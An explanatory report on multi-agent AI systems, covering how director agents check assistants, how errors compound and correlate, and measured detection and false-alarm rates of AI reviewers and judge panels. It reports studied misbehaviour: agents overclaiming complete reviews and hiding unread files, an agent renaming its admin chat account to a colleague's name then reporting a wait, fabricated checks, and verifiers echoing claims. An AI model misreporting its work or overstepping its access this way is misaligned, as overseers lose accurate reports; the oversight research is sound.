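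Handoffs between agents lose information because a director has to compress what it knows into messages, whereas an agent working alone keeps everything it has read in a single record. Li and colleagues measured a related problem in 204 simulated video projects. Before each task, a layer of their software has to match earlier outputs to the inputs the next assistant needs. When GPT-4o, an older model, did the matching, 66 of the 204 projects failed because it could not make the match. Redoing the assistant's work could not fix these failures, since the assistant had never started. Gemini 2.5 Flash completed all 204, so better models may remove much of this matching problem.

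A director can also preserve information that a single agent would forget. Kim and colleagues found that single agents omitted relevant earlier information at rates of 15.8% to 25.2%, compared with 8.3% for systems with a central director. The director's summary loses detail but also brings scattered findings together, so a director could plausibly both lose and preserve information.

Small errors can grow as they move from one agent to the next. Reid and colleagues attribute this partly to the uneven abilities of language models, which may analyse a market expertly and then misread a simple chart. In their invented example, a forecasting agent reads "10.5K units" as "105K units". The purchasing agent accepts the forecast and places rush orders for ten times the material the factory needs. A person in the purchasing department would probably have questioned the number.

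Cascades of this kind are one of six failure modes that Reid and colleagues describe for systems under a single organisation's control. They treat the six as a starting point and not a complete catalogue. Each could occur in the payroll migration:

| Failure mode | How it might look in the payroll migration |
|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failures | The first assistant misreads a column, and the script, test and report all build on the mistake |
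| Communication failures between agents | The warning about mixed hourly and monthly pay never reaches the assistant that writes the script |
| Monoculture collapse | All the agents run on similar models and misread the same abbreviation |
| Conformity bias | The testing assistant drops a correct objection because the others consider the matter settled |
| Deficient theory of mind | The director wrongly assumes that an assistant knows overtime is paid a month late |
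| Mixed motive dynamics | One assistant saves its own budget by skipping rare cases, which costs the next assistant more |

Systems with a central director are most exposed to the first three, in their judgement.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) identifies 14 failure modes and sorts them into three groups: specification, misalignment between agents, and verification. These groups follow the loop fairly closely. A specification failure starts when the director splits the job or writes the assignment, misalignment appears in the handoffs, and a verification failure lets bad work through at the end. This grouping is more useful for finding the step that went wrong, while the six modes of Reid and colleagues are more useful for working out why. Two of those six, monoculture and conformity, explain how a system can have a verification step that still fails.

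### When dividing the work pays

Kim and colleagues ran the largest controlled comparison of these layouts. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in five architectures: a single agent, and teams with an independent, decentralised, centralised or hybrid layout. They used six benchmarks, though one model was unavailable for two of them, which gave 260 configurations of model, architecture and benchmark. All configurations used the same tools and prompts and had matched computing budgets, so the agents in a team had to share the computation that a single agent could use alone.

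The table shows single agents' success rate and the relative change in that rate when teams did the work.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Centralised team | Independent team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | +0.2% | −35% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −1.2% | −11% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 52.2% | −3.1% | −14.9% |
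| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −50.3% | −70.0% |

Averaged over all team layouts and benchmarks, the change was −0.3%, so the effect depends almost entirely on the task. Financial analysis is easy to divide. One assistant can read company filings while another follows the news and a third looks at operations, and the director combines their findings. In PlanCraft, each step depends on the one before. The researchers gave the two benchmarks almost the same complexity score, 0.41 and 0.42, which suggests that the structure of the work matters more than its complexity.

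The payroll migration looks more like PlanCraft in this respect, because the script depends on the mapping and the test depends on the script. On this evidence, a company should not expect a director and four assistants to do the job better than one good agent with the same budget. It might still divide the work to limit each agent's scope or get a second check.

Kim and colleagues also propose that once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time, adding agents tends not to help. They call this their most robust finding, but the support for it is weaker than that. The result that survives their strictest statistical checks is that tasks easy for one agent are also easy for teams. The term that directly measures shrinking returns from extra agents is only suggestive after correction. The 45% threshold did fit 94% of the model and benchmark pairs on the two software benchmarks.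 A score below the threshold doesn't mean that adding agents will help. Single agents did about equally badly on Finance Agent and Terminal-Bench, yet a central director helped greatly on one and hurt on the other.

The researchers then fitted a statistical model to predict a configuration's success rate. It explained about 37% of the variation in results (an R-squared of 0.373) on configurations left out of the fitting. A simpler version that used only the AI model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reached 0.360, so measuring how the agents coordinated added very little. The full version was better at ranking architectures. It identified the best one in 87% of the left-out cases, against 20% for a random choice. But those cases came from the same six benchmarks as the fitting data, and the full version did not predict success rates well on a benchmark left out of the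 fitting.

The strongest models in the study were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025. Newer models can do more alone, so if the threshold holds, a team would add less. The two software benchmarks used only 20 tasks per configuration, so their individual results could be off by about 20 percentage points.

### Two meanings of error amplification

Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times, decentralised teams 7.8 times, hybrid teams 5.1 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures are easy to misread. They estimate, from the recorded text of each run, how much extra work arises when coordination between agents fails.

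Task-level amplification measures how often the system is wrong. It divides the team's failure rate by the single agent's:

A = E(team) / E(single agent), where E = 1 − success rate.

Averaged over all six benchmarks, single agents succeeded 46.6% of the time, independent teams 37.0% and centralised teams 46.3%. The task-level amplification, which is a team's failure rate divided by the single agents' failure rate, is therefore 0.630/0.534, or 1.18, for independent teams and 0.537/0.534, or 1.01, for centralised ones. Kim and colleagues themselves give a range of roughly 1.1 to 1.3.

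Independent teams cannot have failed 17 times as often as single agents, because single agents already failed more than half the time. Even a team that failed every task would have failed only 1.87 times as often. The trace-level figure also did not significantly predict success once the researchers had accounted for other features of coordination (p = 0.658).

Central checking seems to catch some errors. In a separate count of factual errors, teams in which agents checked one another's work or a director checked it made 22.7% fewer than single agents, while independent teams made 4.6% more. Yet centralised teams completed no more tasks than single agents. They averaged 27.7 turns of reasoning, compared with 7.2 for single agents, so the checking probably improved the work while the coordination used up the budget for finishing it.

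### How errors add up

A simple model shows why a director's checks matter more as a job gets longer. Suppose each of n sub-tasks comes back wrong with probability p, and the director's check catches wrong work with probability d, its detection rate. Wrong work gets through only if the assistant errs and the check misses it, which has probability p(1 − d). A sub-task therefore ends up sound with probability 1 − p(1 − d). If one bad part spoils the whole, the job succeeds only when all n parts are sound, so it fails with probability

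1 − (1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ.

If a job has four sub-tasks, each with a 5% error rate, it fails 18.5% of the time when nobody checks the work. A check that catches three quarters of the errors reduces this to 4.9%. With ten sub-tasks, the figures are 40.1% and 11.8%. The three-quarters detection rate is only illustrative, since measured rates vary widely.

The formula assumes that rejected work is correct once redone. If the second attempt is as error-prone as the first and gets the same check, the failure rate for four sub-tasks rises only from 4.9% to 5.1%. False alarms do not appear in the formula because they waste time without letting errors through.

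A more serious omission is the plan itself. Let q be the probability that the director splits the job wrongly and that no later check notices. The job then fails with probability

1 − (1 − q)(1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ.

If q is also 5%, the failure rate with four sub-tasks and d = 0.75 is 9.7%. Perfect checking of the assistants would only reduce it to 5%, so beyond some point a company gains more by having someone examine the plan than by checking the assistants more closely.

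The model also assumes that errors are independent across sub-tasks, and that the director's errors are independent of the assistants'. When errors affect several sub-tasks together, a given job is less likely to fail, but more of it is wrong when it does. Errors the director shares with its assistants are worse, because the director misses them, which lowers its detection rate, d. Suppose one in five assistant errors comes from a misunderstanding the director shares, and the director catches none of those but 75% of the rest. Then d is 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%, and the four-part job fails 7.8% of the time instead of 4.9%.

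## How a director checks its assistants, and how often it is right

The 75% detection rate in the payroll calculation was an assumption. Measured rates range from about 5% to over 90%, depending largely on what the checker can look at. A director can approve a step before an assistant takes it, read the finished work, run tests, prove that the work meets a formal specification, or pass doubtful cases to a more capable checker.

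### Two ways for a checker to be wrong

A checker can accept wrong work or reject correct work, so describing it takes both its detection rate, d, and its false-alarm rate, f (the shares of wrong and of correct work that it rejects). Neither means much alone, since a director that rejected everything would have a d of 100% and also an f of 100%. Youden's J, a measure from medical testing, combines them:

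J = d − f.

J is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one that rejects wrong and correct work at the same rate, as a coin flip would.

The principal mostly wants to know how much of the accepted work is wrong. Suppose the assistants return 1,000 pieces of work and 10% are wrong, and the director has d = 80% and f = 10%. It accepts 20 of the 100 wrong pieces and 810 of the 900 correct ones, so 20 of the 830 accepted pieces are wrong, or 2.4%. With p for the share of work that is wrong to begin with, the general formula is

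p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

The director also rejects 170 pieces, 90 of which were correct, so more than half of the rework is unnecessary even with a checker this good.

When J is 0, the terms 1 − d and 1 − f cancel, leaving p, so accepted work is wrong as often as unchecked work. Two checkers with the same J can behave differently. With p at 10%, a checker with d = 23% and f = 8% leaves 8.5% of accepted work wrong. A checker with d = 95% and f = 80% has the same J of 0.15 and leaves 2.7% wrong, but it rejects four fifths of the correct work. Which checker is better depends on how bad an error is compared with a second attempt.

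### Approving a step before it is taken

A checker that reviews a step beforehand can see the proposed action and the record so far, but not the result. The Director in Yang and colleagues' customer service system reviews orders and refunds this way before they go through. The automatic plan approval in Claude Code's teams is not a real check, and its detection rate is zero.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which such a check might have helped. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was kept. It was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner" instead of looking Alex up. It then sent the question to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

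The chat software accepted the new account name, but the task did not require the change, so a checker that compared the action with the task would have had good reason to refuse it. Checking later would have been less useful, because resetting the agent's memory does not restore the old name.

Approval is less effective against an error spread over several reasonable steps. If the second payroll assistant asks to run its script on the test copy, the request is within its scope and does no damage. But the script misreads the "rate" column, and to find that error the director would have to review the work as well as approve the step, by opening the script and comparing it with some contracts.

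### Reading the finished work

A director that reads finished work sees the result and usually the assistant's own account of it. It cannot see what the assistant skipped unless it also looks at the assistant's activity record.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured how far such accounts can be trusted. They asked twelve models to review sets of files, such as the code of a billing service or a collection of mathematical proofs, and compared each final report with the record of which files the agent had opened. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file entirely unread. In 80.4% of those runs, the report either claimed a complete review or did not mention the unread files.

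Wang and colleagues cite these figures as 68% and 80%. The 80% is the share of incomplete runs that ended with a misleading report. Of all runs, about 55% did. Smyth and colleagues made their five scenarios demanding on purpose and warn against applying the rates to all agent work.

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted, while agents that had opened every file missed 32.4%.

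In another 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues either required or forbade the agent to use subagents. The agent opened more of the files when it had to use them. But when a review with subagents was still incomplete, the agent concealed this in its final report in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. Smyth and colleagues also cite Anthropic's acknowledgement that Claude Opus 5 can pass subagents' claims on to users without verifying them.

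This kind of misreporting is easy to detect, because ordinary software can compare the files an assistant opened with the files it was given. If the testing assistant reports that it tested 2,000 payroll records but its activity record shows 50, the director can reject the report without using any judgement.

An assistant can also unknowingly report a wrong value that a tool returned. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) gave six models 24 multi-step tasks and inserted a single fault into the tools they used. The models treated the fault as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, but in 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number off by 20% to 60%. Prompting them to check each result made no measurable difference.

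Wang and colleagues also cite these rates but leave out the original study's baseline. The agents reported a problem in 26.8% of trials with no inserted fault. If that is the false-alarm rate, J is only 0.32 for the plausible wrong values, despite the 59% detection rate. The true false-alarm rate is probably lower, because the test environments sometimes produced real errors of their own. The models were also small or fairly old by late 2026.

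### Ten models review one another's code

The largest of these tests of reading finished work is *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, by Amazon researchers Cuadron and Gupta (2026). They built 280 sequences of 20 programming requests from the histories of 140 open-source projects and had ten models work through them with nobody checking. They then judged the result of each request using tests the models never saw. The models completed 66% to 84% of individual requests but on average only 51% of whole sequences. Requests that followed an unnoticed mistake failed about twice as often as those that started from sound code.

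The researchers then asked whether a second model could catch the mistakes. From each of the ten models they took 109 wrong implementations and paired each with a correct implementation of the same request by the same model. Every model reviewed all 2,180 items. A reviewer could read the code, write its own tests and run them, using up to 60 model calls and 45 minutes of program run time. It then accepted the work, rejected it or abstained.

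Seven of the ten reviewers were lenient and accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations. The other three, all from OpenAI, were strict and rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. No reviewer had a J above 0.15. The best of them, Claude Opus 5.5, rejected the wrong version and accepted the correct one in only 18.8% of pairs.

The table applies the formula to some of the measured rates, assuming 10% of the work is wrong. For Kraishan's agents, "rejected" means they treated a tool's result as a problem.

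| Checker | d | f | J | Accepted work that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, reviewing code | 23.0% | 7.8% | 0.15 | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, reviewing code | 11.1% | 2.8% | 0.08 | 9.2% |
| Kimi K3, reviewing code | 7.6% | 3.5% | 0.04 | 9.6% |
| GPT-5.6, reviewing code | 45.1% | 41.5% | 0.04 | 9.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra, reviewing code | 59.6% | 58.4% | 0.01 | 9.7% |
| Kraishan's agents, explicit errors | 91.3% | 26.8% | 0.65 | 1.3% |
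| Kraishan's agents, plausible wrong values | 58.8% | 26.8% | 0.32 | 5.9% |

A director that used GPT-6 Astra as its reviewer would send back more than half of all work, yet the work it accepted would contain nearly the same proportion of errors as unreviewed work. An error rate of 10% is low for this benchmark, where the models got 16% to 34% of requests wrong. If 25% of the work were wrong, review by Claude Opus 5.5 would reduce the share of errors in accepted work only to about 22%.

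The reviewers did not know who had written the code, because the researchers had removed identifying information. They can't have had the hidden tests either, since those would have settled every case. They had to work out what the request required, and their own tests did not help much. Those tests ran and exercised the code in 94% to 98% of reviews, but the wrong version failed and the correct one passed in at most 12.8% of usable pairs.

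Hiding the author's name did not remove all favouritism. The OpenAI models accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong implementations, compared with 37% to 52% of those by other models. A likely reason is that the reviewer misreads the request in the same way as the author. This favouritism matters for products in which the director and its assistants run on the same model.

### Running tests

A test shows how the work behaves only on the cases someone chose, and it can be wrong if its author misunderstood the task. The payroll test therefore uses old payslips rather than the director's own reading of the "rate" column.

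In the sequences, agents declared a request done once their own tests passed, but Cuadron and Gupta found that these tests barely lowered the chance of a miss. The researchers also had four models write tests from the specification alone. Depending on the model, these tests rejected 13% to 84% of wrong implementations but accepted the human developers' correct code only 30% to 56% of the time. The figures for wrong implementations are rough because they come from at most 20 projects per model.

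External tests are more useful. In another experiment, the hidden tests acted as a perfect checker, with a d of 100% and an f of 0. After each failed request, the agent learned only that verification had failed and got one chance to repair its work. Average completion of the sequences rose from 51% to 59%, with gains of 1 to 22 percentage points for individual models.

That is a modest gain for a perfect detector, because detecting an error does not repair it. After the message, the models repaired 28% to 60% of the newly failing tests, compared with 8% to 30% without it. The repairs also broke things, and the share of sequences in which a working test later failed rose by 3 to 9 percentage points. In the simple model of how errors add up, rejected work comes back correct, which is too optimistic here. Telling the agent which tests had failed achieved about as much as three rounds of rejection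 without that information.

Cuadron and Gupta also measured the effect of false alarms by telling two of the models at random that correct work had failed. About 98% of these needless repairs left the work passing. A false-alarm rate of 10% lowered completion by at most two points, while a rate of 50% removed most of the benefit of checking. A director can therefore lean towards rejecting doubtful work when a second attempt takes little time or money. This would be less true on a live payroll system, where an unnecessary correction could change someone's pay.

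### Proof against a specification

A formal proof covers every case that the specification describes, including cases nobody thought to test. But it is difficult to turn an ordinary request into a specification. *FormalJudge* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model for this translation and a conventional program to handle the logic.

The system works in four steps:

1. A language model breaks the request into small factual questions that can be answered from the record of the agent's actions.
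2. Ordinary software reads off the answers that are already in a structured form, such as prices and dates. The language model answers the rest.
3. The system writes the requirements in Dafny, a programming language for stating properties that a computer can prove.
4. Z3, an automatic theorem prover, checks whether the facts satisfy all the requirements.

In the researchers' example, a user wants a trip to Paris for at most $800, with the hotel booking starting on the day of arrival. The agent books a flight for $450 and a hotel for $300, which is within budget. But the flight arrives on 16 March and the hotel booking starts on 15 March, so the proof fails. A language model reading the whole record might overlook the one-day difference.

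The example also shows where this check can go wrong. The user asked for a hotel booking that starts on the arrival date, but the formal rule allows it to start on or after that date. A booking from 18 March would pass, leaving the traveller without a hotel for two nights. The prover would also accept a false fact if the language model extracted one.

Zhou and colleagues tested FormalJudge on records from seven models, using benchmarks for unsafe behaviour, broken user constraints and fabricated results. They report an average improvement of 16.6% over baselines in which a language model judges the record directly. The baselines included a judge that received neatly organised data and one that could write and run Python programs. FormalJudge beat them on every benchmark and for every agent model, which suggests that the gain does not come only from tidier input or from using code.

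The system could also use a weak model to judge a stronger agent. A judge with 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, was over 90% accurate at detecting deception by agents with 72 billion parameters. When Zhou and colleagues gave the agents the results of the formal check, accuracy rose from 70.7% to 99.8% over three rounds, while feedback from ordinary language-model judges brought no improvement.

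All of these accuracy figures measure agreement with the majority vote of a panel of three language models, which the researchers treated as the correct answer. A judge that catches an error the panel missed is therefore marked wrong. One panel member, Claude Opus 4.5, was also the judge in the main comparison. This overlap makes the absolute scores less reliable, but it does not explain the gain over the baselines, which used the same judge. Accuracy also combines d and f in one number, so it cannot go into the formula.

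### Passing hard cases up

A director can save its best checker for difficult cases. A lower checker reviews the work first and passes these cases up with its assessment, so the best checker never sees work that the lower one approved.

Suppose a first checker flags 60% of wrong work and 20% of correct work, and passes only the flagged work to a second checker. The second rejects 90% of the wrong work it receives and 10% of the correct work. Together they reject 54% of all wrong work (d) and 2% of all correct work (f). The second checker removes most of the false alarms, but it cannot raise detection above the 60% that the first one flagged.

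In *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) built a system of this kind for medical questions. It is modelled on how nurses refer cases to physicians, and physicians to specialists. One component recruits agents with suitable expertise and another assigns them to three tiers. Each agent gives a risk level, its confidence, its reasons and a recommendation on whether to escalate. If any agent recommends escalation, the case goes to the next tier, which can refuse it and return it with comments. A final agent reads all the opinions and decides.

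The system scored highest on all five medical safety benchmarks when it ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its clearest lead was in triage, which means deciding how urgently patients need care. It scored 62.0% there, compared with 57.1% for the best alternatives and 53.2% for a single model given only the question. It scored 64.6% on resistance to adversarial prompts, compared with 60.6% for a group of models that debated. Its leads on the other three benchmarks were within the reported margins of error.

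More opinions did not help by themselves. A majority vote among several models scored below the single model on three of the five benchmarks.

The researchers ran ablations, removing or changing parts of the system, and the results suggest that the bottom tier matters most. Removing it reduced safety the most, and putting the more advanced models there improved performance by over 2% compared with less favourable arrangements. This fits the arithmetic above, since the bottom tier comes first and a weak one limits everything after it. Adaptive tiers also performed over 3.2% better than a fixed single tier.

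Low confidence was a poor predictor of when the system would ask for human review. Agents often asked when they were more than 90% confident, mostly because they judged the risk to be high or critical. In a separate study, feedback from clinicians raised triage accuracy from 40% to 60%. Neither result measures how often assistants' errors are caught, because the benchmarks score only the final answer.

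### Where errors enter and which checks reach them

Early checks are more valuable on long tasks. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* that agents fail on these tasks because they rarely catch or reverse a single early mistake, not because they make mistakes more often.

Wang and colleagues traced errors through 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Most of the runs involved answering research questions. In the 88 runs where they could compare positions, the error typically entered 18% of the way through. The largest group of errors across all 95 runs, 42%, were wrong decisions by an agent that had adequate information. Another 26% were fabrications, such as reporting a check that never happened.

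In 68 runs, evidence in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. Agents acted on it in only seven of those runs. In 19 others, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on. For example, one verifier noted that some gyms' distances were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified.

The researchers then judged which checks would have seen and reached each error:

| Check | Share of failed runs it would have reached |
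|---|---|
| Independent judge that reads evidence the worker did not use | 74% |
| Task requirements and limits fixed at the start | 67% |
| Comparing beliefs with the actual environment before acting | 43% |
| Recording the source of every stored fact | 38% |
| Human review | 33% |
| Tests | 21% |

Setting fixed requirements at the start helps guard against the director's own errors. In ten runs, the director garbled or replaced the task when handing it to its assistants, so they answered the wrong question. A check against the director's version of the task could have passed their answers.

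The 74% is the share of errors that an independent judge could in principle catch. Nobody ran such a judge to see whether it would catch them, so the figure isn't directly comparable to the code-review results, though it looks much more encouraging. The sample also contains only failed runs, so it cannot show how often a judge would reject correct work. A language model did the annotation, and the researchers have not yet compared it with human annotators.

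In 29 of the runs, some agent or tool flagged a problem, but no response fully removed the error. The same selection affects this result, because runs in which a check succeeded would mostly have ended well and so would not be in the sample. The study does show a common way for checks to fail. The director detects a loop and changes the next action, but keeps the false belief that caused the loop.

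### Why the results differ

The studies of code review and formal proof both found that a capable model is a poor judge when it has to assess a whole piece of work without help, so their results conflict less than they appear to. Cuadron and Gupta's reviewers were right 53% of the time. On one of the FormalJudge benchmarks, a language model judging directly agreed with the reference answers in 53% to 72% of cases. FormalJudge improved on this by asking the model smaller questions and not relying on it for the logic.

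Some tasks also suit this approach better than others. A travel booking has prices and dates that a program can compare. In Cuadron and Gupta's sample, the most common fault in the wrong code that models had submitted as finished was damage to a feature the request had not mentioned. A reviewer has to think of checking that feature to find the damage.

The information a director has probably makes the largest difference to how well it catches errors. Kraishan's agents detected 91% of failures when a tool failed openly but only 59% when it returned a plausible wrong number, although their abilities were the same in both cases. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, the outside message likewise improved the work of models that could not find the errors themselves. A set of old payslips may therefore help the payroll director more than a better model would.

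Strictness explains most of the difference between reviewers with similar values of J. All ten code reviewers worked under the same protocol, but the OpenAI models rejected far more work, both correct and incorrect. A developer who tells a lenient reviewer to be stricter should expect a similar shift: the reviewer will catch more errors but also send back more correct work. That may be worthwhile before an irreversible step, such as writing to the live payroll, but the instruction gives the reviewer no new way to tell wrong work from correct work.

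## Errors that director and assistants share

A director cannot catch an assistant's mistake if it makes the same mistake itself, as the misread "rate" column in the payroll migration showed. The protection a check gives the company therefore depends on both how often each system is wrong and how often they are wrong about the same cases.

### How often both are wrong

Suppose an assistant gets a share p of cases wrong, and the director, working out the answers for itself, gets a share q wrong. (Earlier, q was the risk of a bad plan. Here it is the director's error rate on single cases.) If their errors are independent, both are wrong in a share pq of cases. If the errors are correlated, the share is

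pq + φ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)).

φ (phi) is the ordinary correlation coefficient between the two systems' errors, with each case scored 1 if a system gets it wrong and 0 if it gets it right. If the systems' error rates are p and q, their scores have standard deviations √(p(1 − p)) and √(q(1 − q)). Multiplying φ by both gives the covariance, which is how far the rate of joint errors exceeds pq, the rate expected by chance. φ is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when both systems fail on exactly the same cases.

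The table applies this to the 2,000 payroll records, with each system wrong on 10% of them. It assumes that each record has two possible answers, such as hourly or monthly, and that the director accepts a record when its answer matches the assistant's.

| φ | Records both get wrong | Detection rate | Accepted records that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 90% | 1.2% |
| 0.25 | 65 | 67.5% | 3.8% |
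| 0.5 | 110 | 45% | 6.0% |
| 0.75 | 155 | 22.5% | 8.1% |
| 1 | 200 | 0% | 10.0% |

At φ = 0.5, both systems are wrong on the same 5.5% of records instead of 1%, and the director's detection rate has halved, although neither system has become less accurate. The director also rejects 9% of the records instead of 18%, and its false-alarm rate falls from 10% to 5%. The change is easy to miss from outside, and an auditor who saw only the drop in rejections might conclude that the assistants had improved.

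When p and q are equal, the detection rate is (1 − p)(1 − φ), which is an independent director's rate multiplied by 1 − φ. In *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, Anchan and Sen (2026) reduce a checker's detection rate by the same kind of factor in a mathematical model of multi-agent systems. They note that their result on checkers rests on an untested hypothesis.

A more accurate director can still miss many of the assistant's errors if the two tend to err on the same records. When the director errs on 5% of records and the assistant on 10%, the director would miss 5% of the assistant's errors if their errors were independent, but 38% if the correlation between their errors were φ = 0.5.

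### Model, conversation and evidence

Most current directors run on the same model as their assistants, or on a related one, and may therefore make the same errors. These models learned from much the same text, so an abbreviation that misleads one will often mislead the other.

A checker can also pick up an error by reading the conversation that produced it. *TeamBench* (2026), which tests agent teams with separate planners, executors and verifiers, examines 384 cases in which the verifier accepted bad work. In one recurring pattern, the "echo verdict", the verifier repeated the executor's claim that the job was finished and did not compare the work with the requirements. A different model could make the same mistake if it saw the same claim first.

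Shared evidence can mislead systems that have nothing else in common. If the heading "rate" is the only information available, a model from another company, or a person, could easily misread it too. Anchan and Sen describe a theorem by other researchers that, without new information from outside, a network of agents cannot decide better than one ideal decision-maker who sees everything they see. Real agents are far from ideal, so a second reader may still notice something the first one missed, but additional readers cannot recover a fact that is absent from the file.

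Training can also give systems a reason to agree with each other, which is a different problem from making the same honest mistake.

Most of the measurements below come from models that answered the same questions separately, with no shared conversation, so the results mainly reflect similarity between the models. Ambiguous questions also cause some of the shared errors, because every model reads the same wording.

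### Identical wrong answers from different models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of shared errors. It covers 349 models that answered 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a HuggingFace leaderboard, and 71 models that answered 14,042 questions on Helm, a Stanford University leaderboard. For each pair of models, the researchers counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on the questions both got wrong.

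When two models both answered a Helm question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would have matched a third of the time. On the HuggingFace leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the rate was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% for random choice. The rate was above chance for every pair of models on that leaderboard and for 97.5% of pairs on Helm.

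These percentages differ from φ, which describes how often two models are wrong together. The 60% is how often their answers match when both are wrong. In the other 40% of those cases, a director that compares its own answer with the assistant's can see that they differ and investigate. A director that only judges the assistant's answer right or wrong doesn't get this warning.

The researchers also found that models from the same company gave identical wrong answers 6.6 percentage points more often on the HuggingFace leaderboard and 2.2 points more often on Helm. A shared base architecture added 7.6 points on HuggingFace. More accurate models also shared more wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. The researchers estimated that two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched about 5 points more often on HuggingFace and 13.5 points more often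 on Helm. Two highly accurate models from different companies may therefore share more errors than two less accurate models from the same company.

A Google model and one from the company Writer had no publicly stated connection, but they gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong on Helm. A buyer who chose those two for variety would have gained almost nothing.

Kim, Garg and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well 60 people's résumés suited 30 jobs. In a simulation based on these ratings, 20 firms hiring for the same kind of job each picked a model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it rated highest. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the 0.3% expected if the firms had chosen applicants at random. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable for the job, so not all of the gap is error, but it does show how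 far from independent separate decisions can be.

### Judges favour models like themselves

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure of similarity that takes account of accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on most questions even if their errors are unrelated, so raw agreement makes strong models look more alike than they are. The researchers' measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement or CAPA, is

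κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Observed agreement is calculated by multiplying the probabilities that the two models give to each option, adding up the products for each question, and averaging over all questions. Expected agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracies as the two being compared would reach if their wrong answers were spread evenly over the wrong options. Suppose two models each answer half of a set of four-option questions correctly and always commit to one option. They would agree by chance on 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 1/3, or 33.3%, of the questions. If they agree on 60%, κ is 0.40. Unlike φ, κ counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

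The researchers then tested whether similarity affects judging. Nine models judged the written answers of 39 models to questions from a set of 8,707, deciding from their own knowledge whether each answer was right. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. Accuracy explains part of this correlation, since capable models resemble capable judges and also deserve higher scores. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 for every judge.

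In one case, a large Qwen model acting as judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. A director that chose its assistants by the judge's scores would have picked the weaker model.

Kim, Garg and colleagues found a similar effect when they used one model's answers to grade another's. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own, and it underrated more accurate models.

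Goel and colleagues also report that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, which agrees with the accuracy effect on the two leaderboards. Both studies tested models from generations such as Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, which developers have since replaced. If the trend has continued, current models' mistakes overlap more, but neither study tested those models.

### What a panel of checkers is worth

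A director could consult several checkers and take a majority vote. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that if voters decide independently and each is right more often than not, the majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be right. When voters' errors are correlated, it is useful to estimate how many independent voters would be as reliable as the group.

The answer comes from the variance of an average. Suppose k checkers have the same error rate, so that their error scores have the same variance, v, and every pair has correlation φ. The variance of their average score is

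(v/k) × [1 + (k − 1)φ].

For n independent checkers it would be v/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of checkers:

n = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ].

When φ = 0, n equals k. As k grows, n approaches 1/φ, so at φ = 0.5 a panel of any size is worth at most two independent checkers.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied this formula from survey statistics to nine models from seven companies, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each of the 1,000 test items, 100 people had chosen a label, and the majority label counted as correct. The average φ was 0.391, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. RewardBench is closer to a director's work because the judge has to pick the better of two answers. On that benchmark, φ was 0.440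 and the nine were equivalent to 1.99 independent judges.

The panel was right on 72.0% of the sentence pairs, compared with 71.8% for its best member. On RewardBench and two other sets of sentences, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points. Identifying the best member requires knowing the correct answers, so a company could not always use it instead of the panel. Kohli calculates that the panel would have been right about 94% of the time on the main task if the judges had voted independently with the same individual error rates.

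Agreement among all nine judges was much weaker evidence than it looked. They were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 9.1% of those, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. A director that reported "nine out of nine checkers approved" would give an auditor too much confidence in the result.

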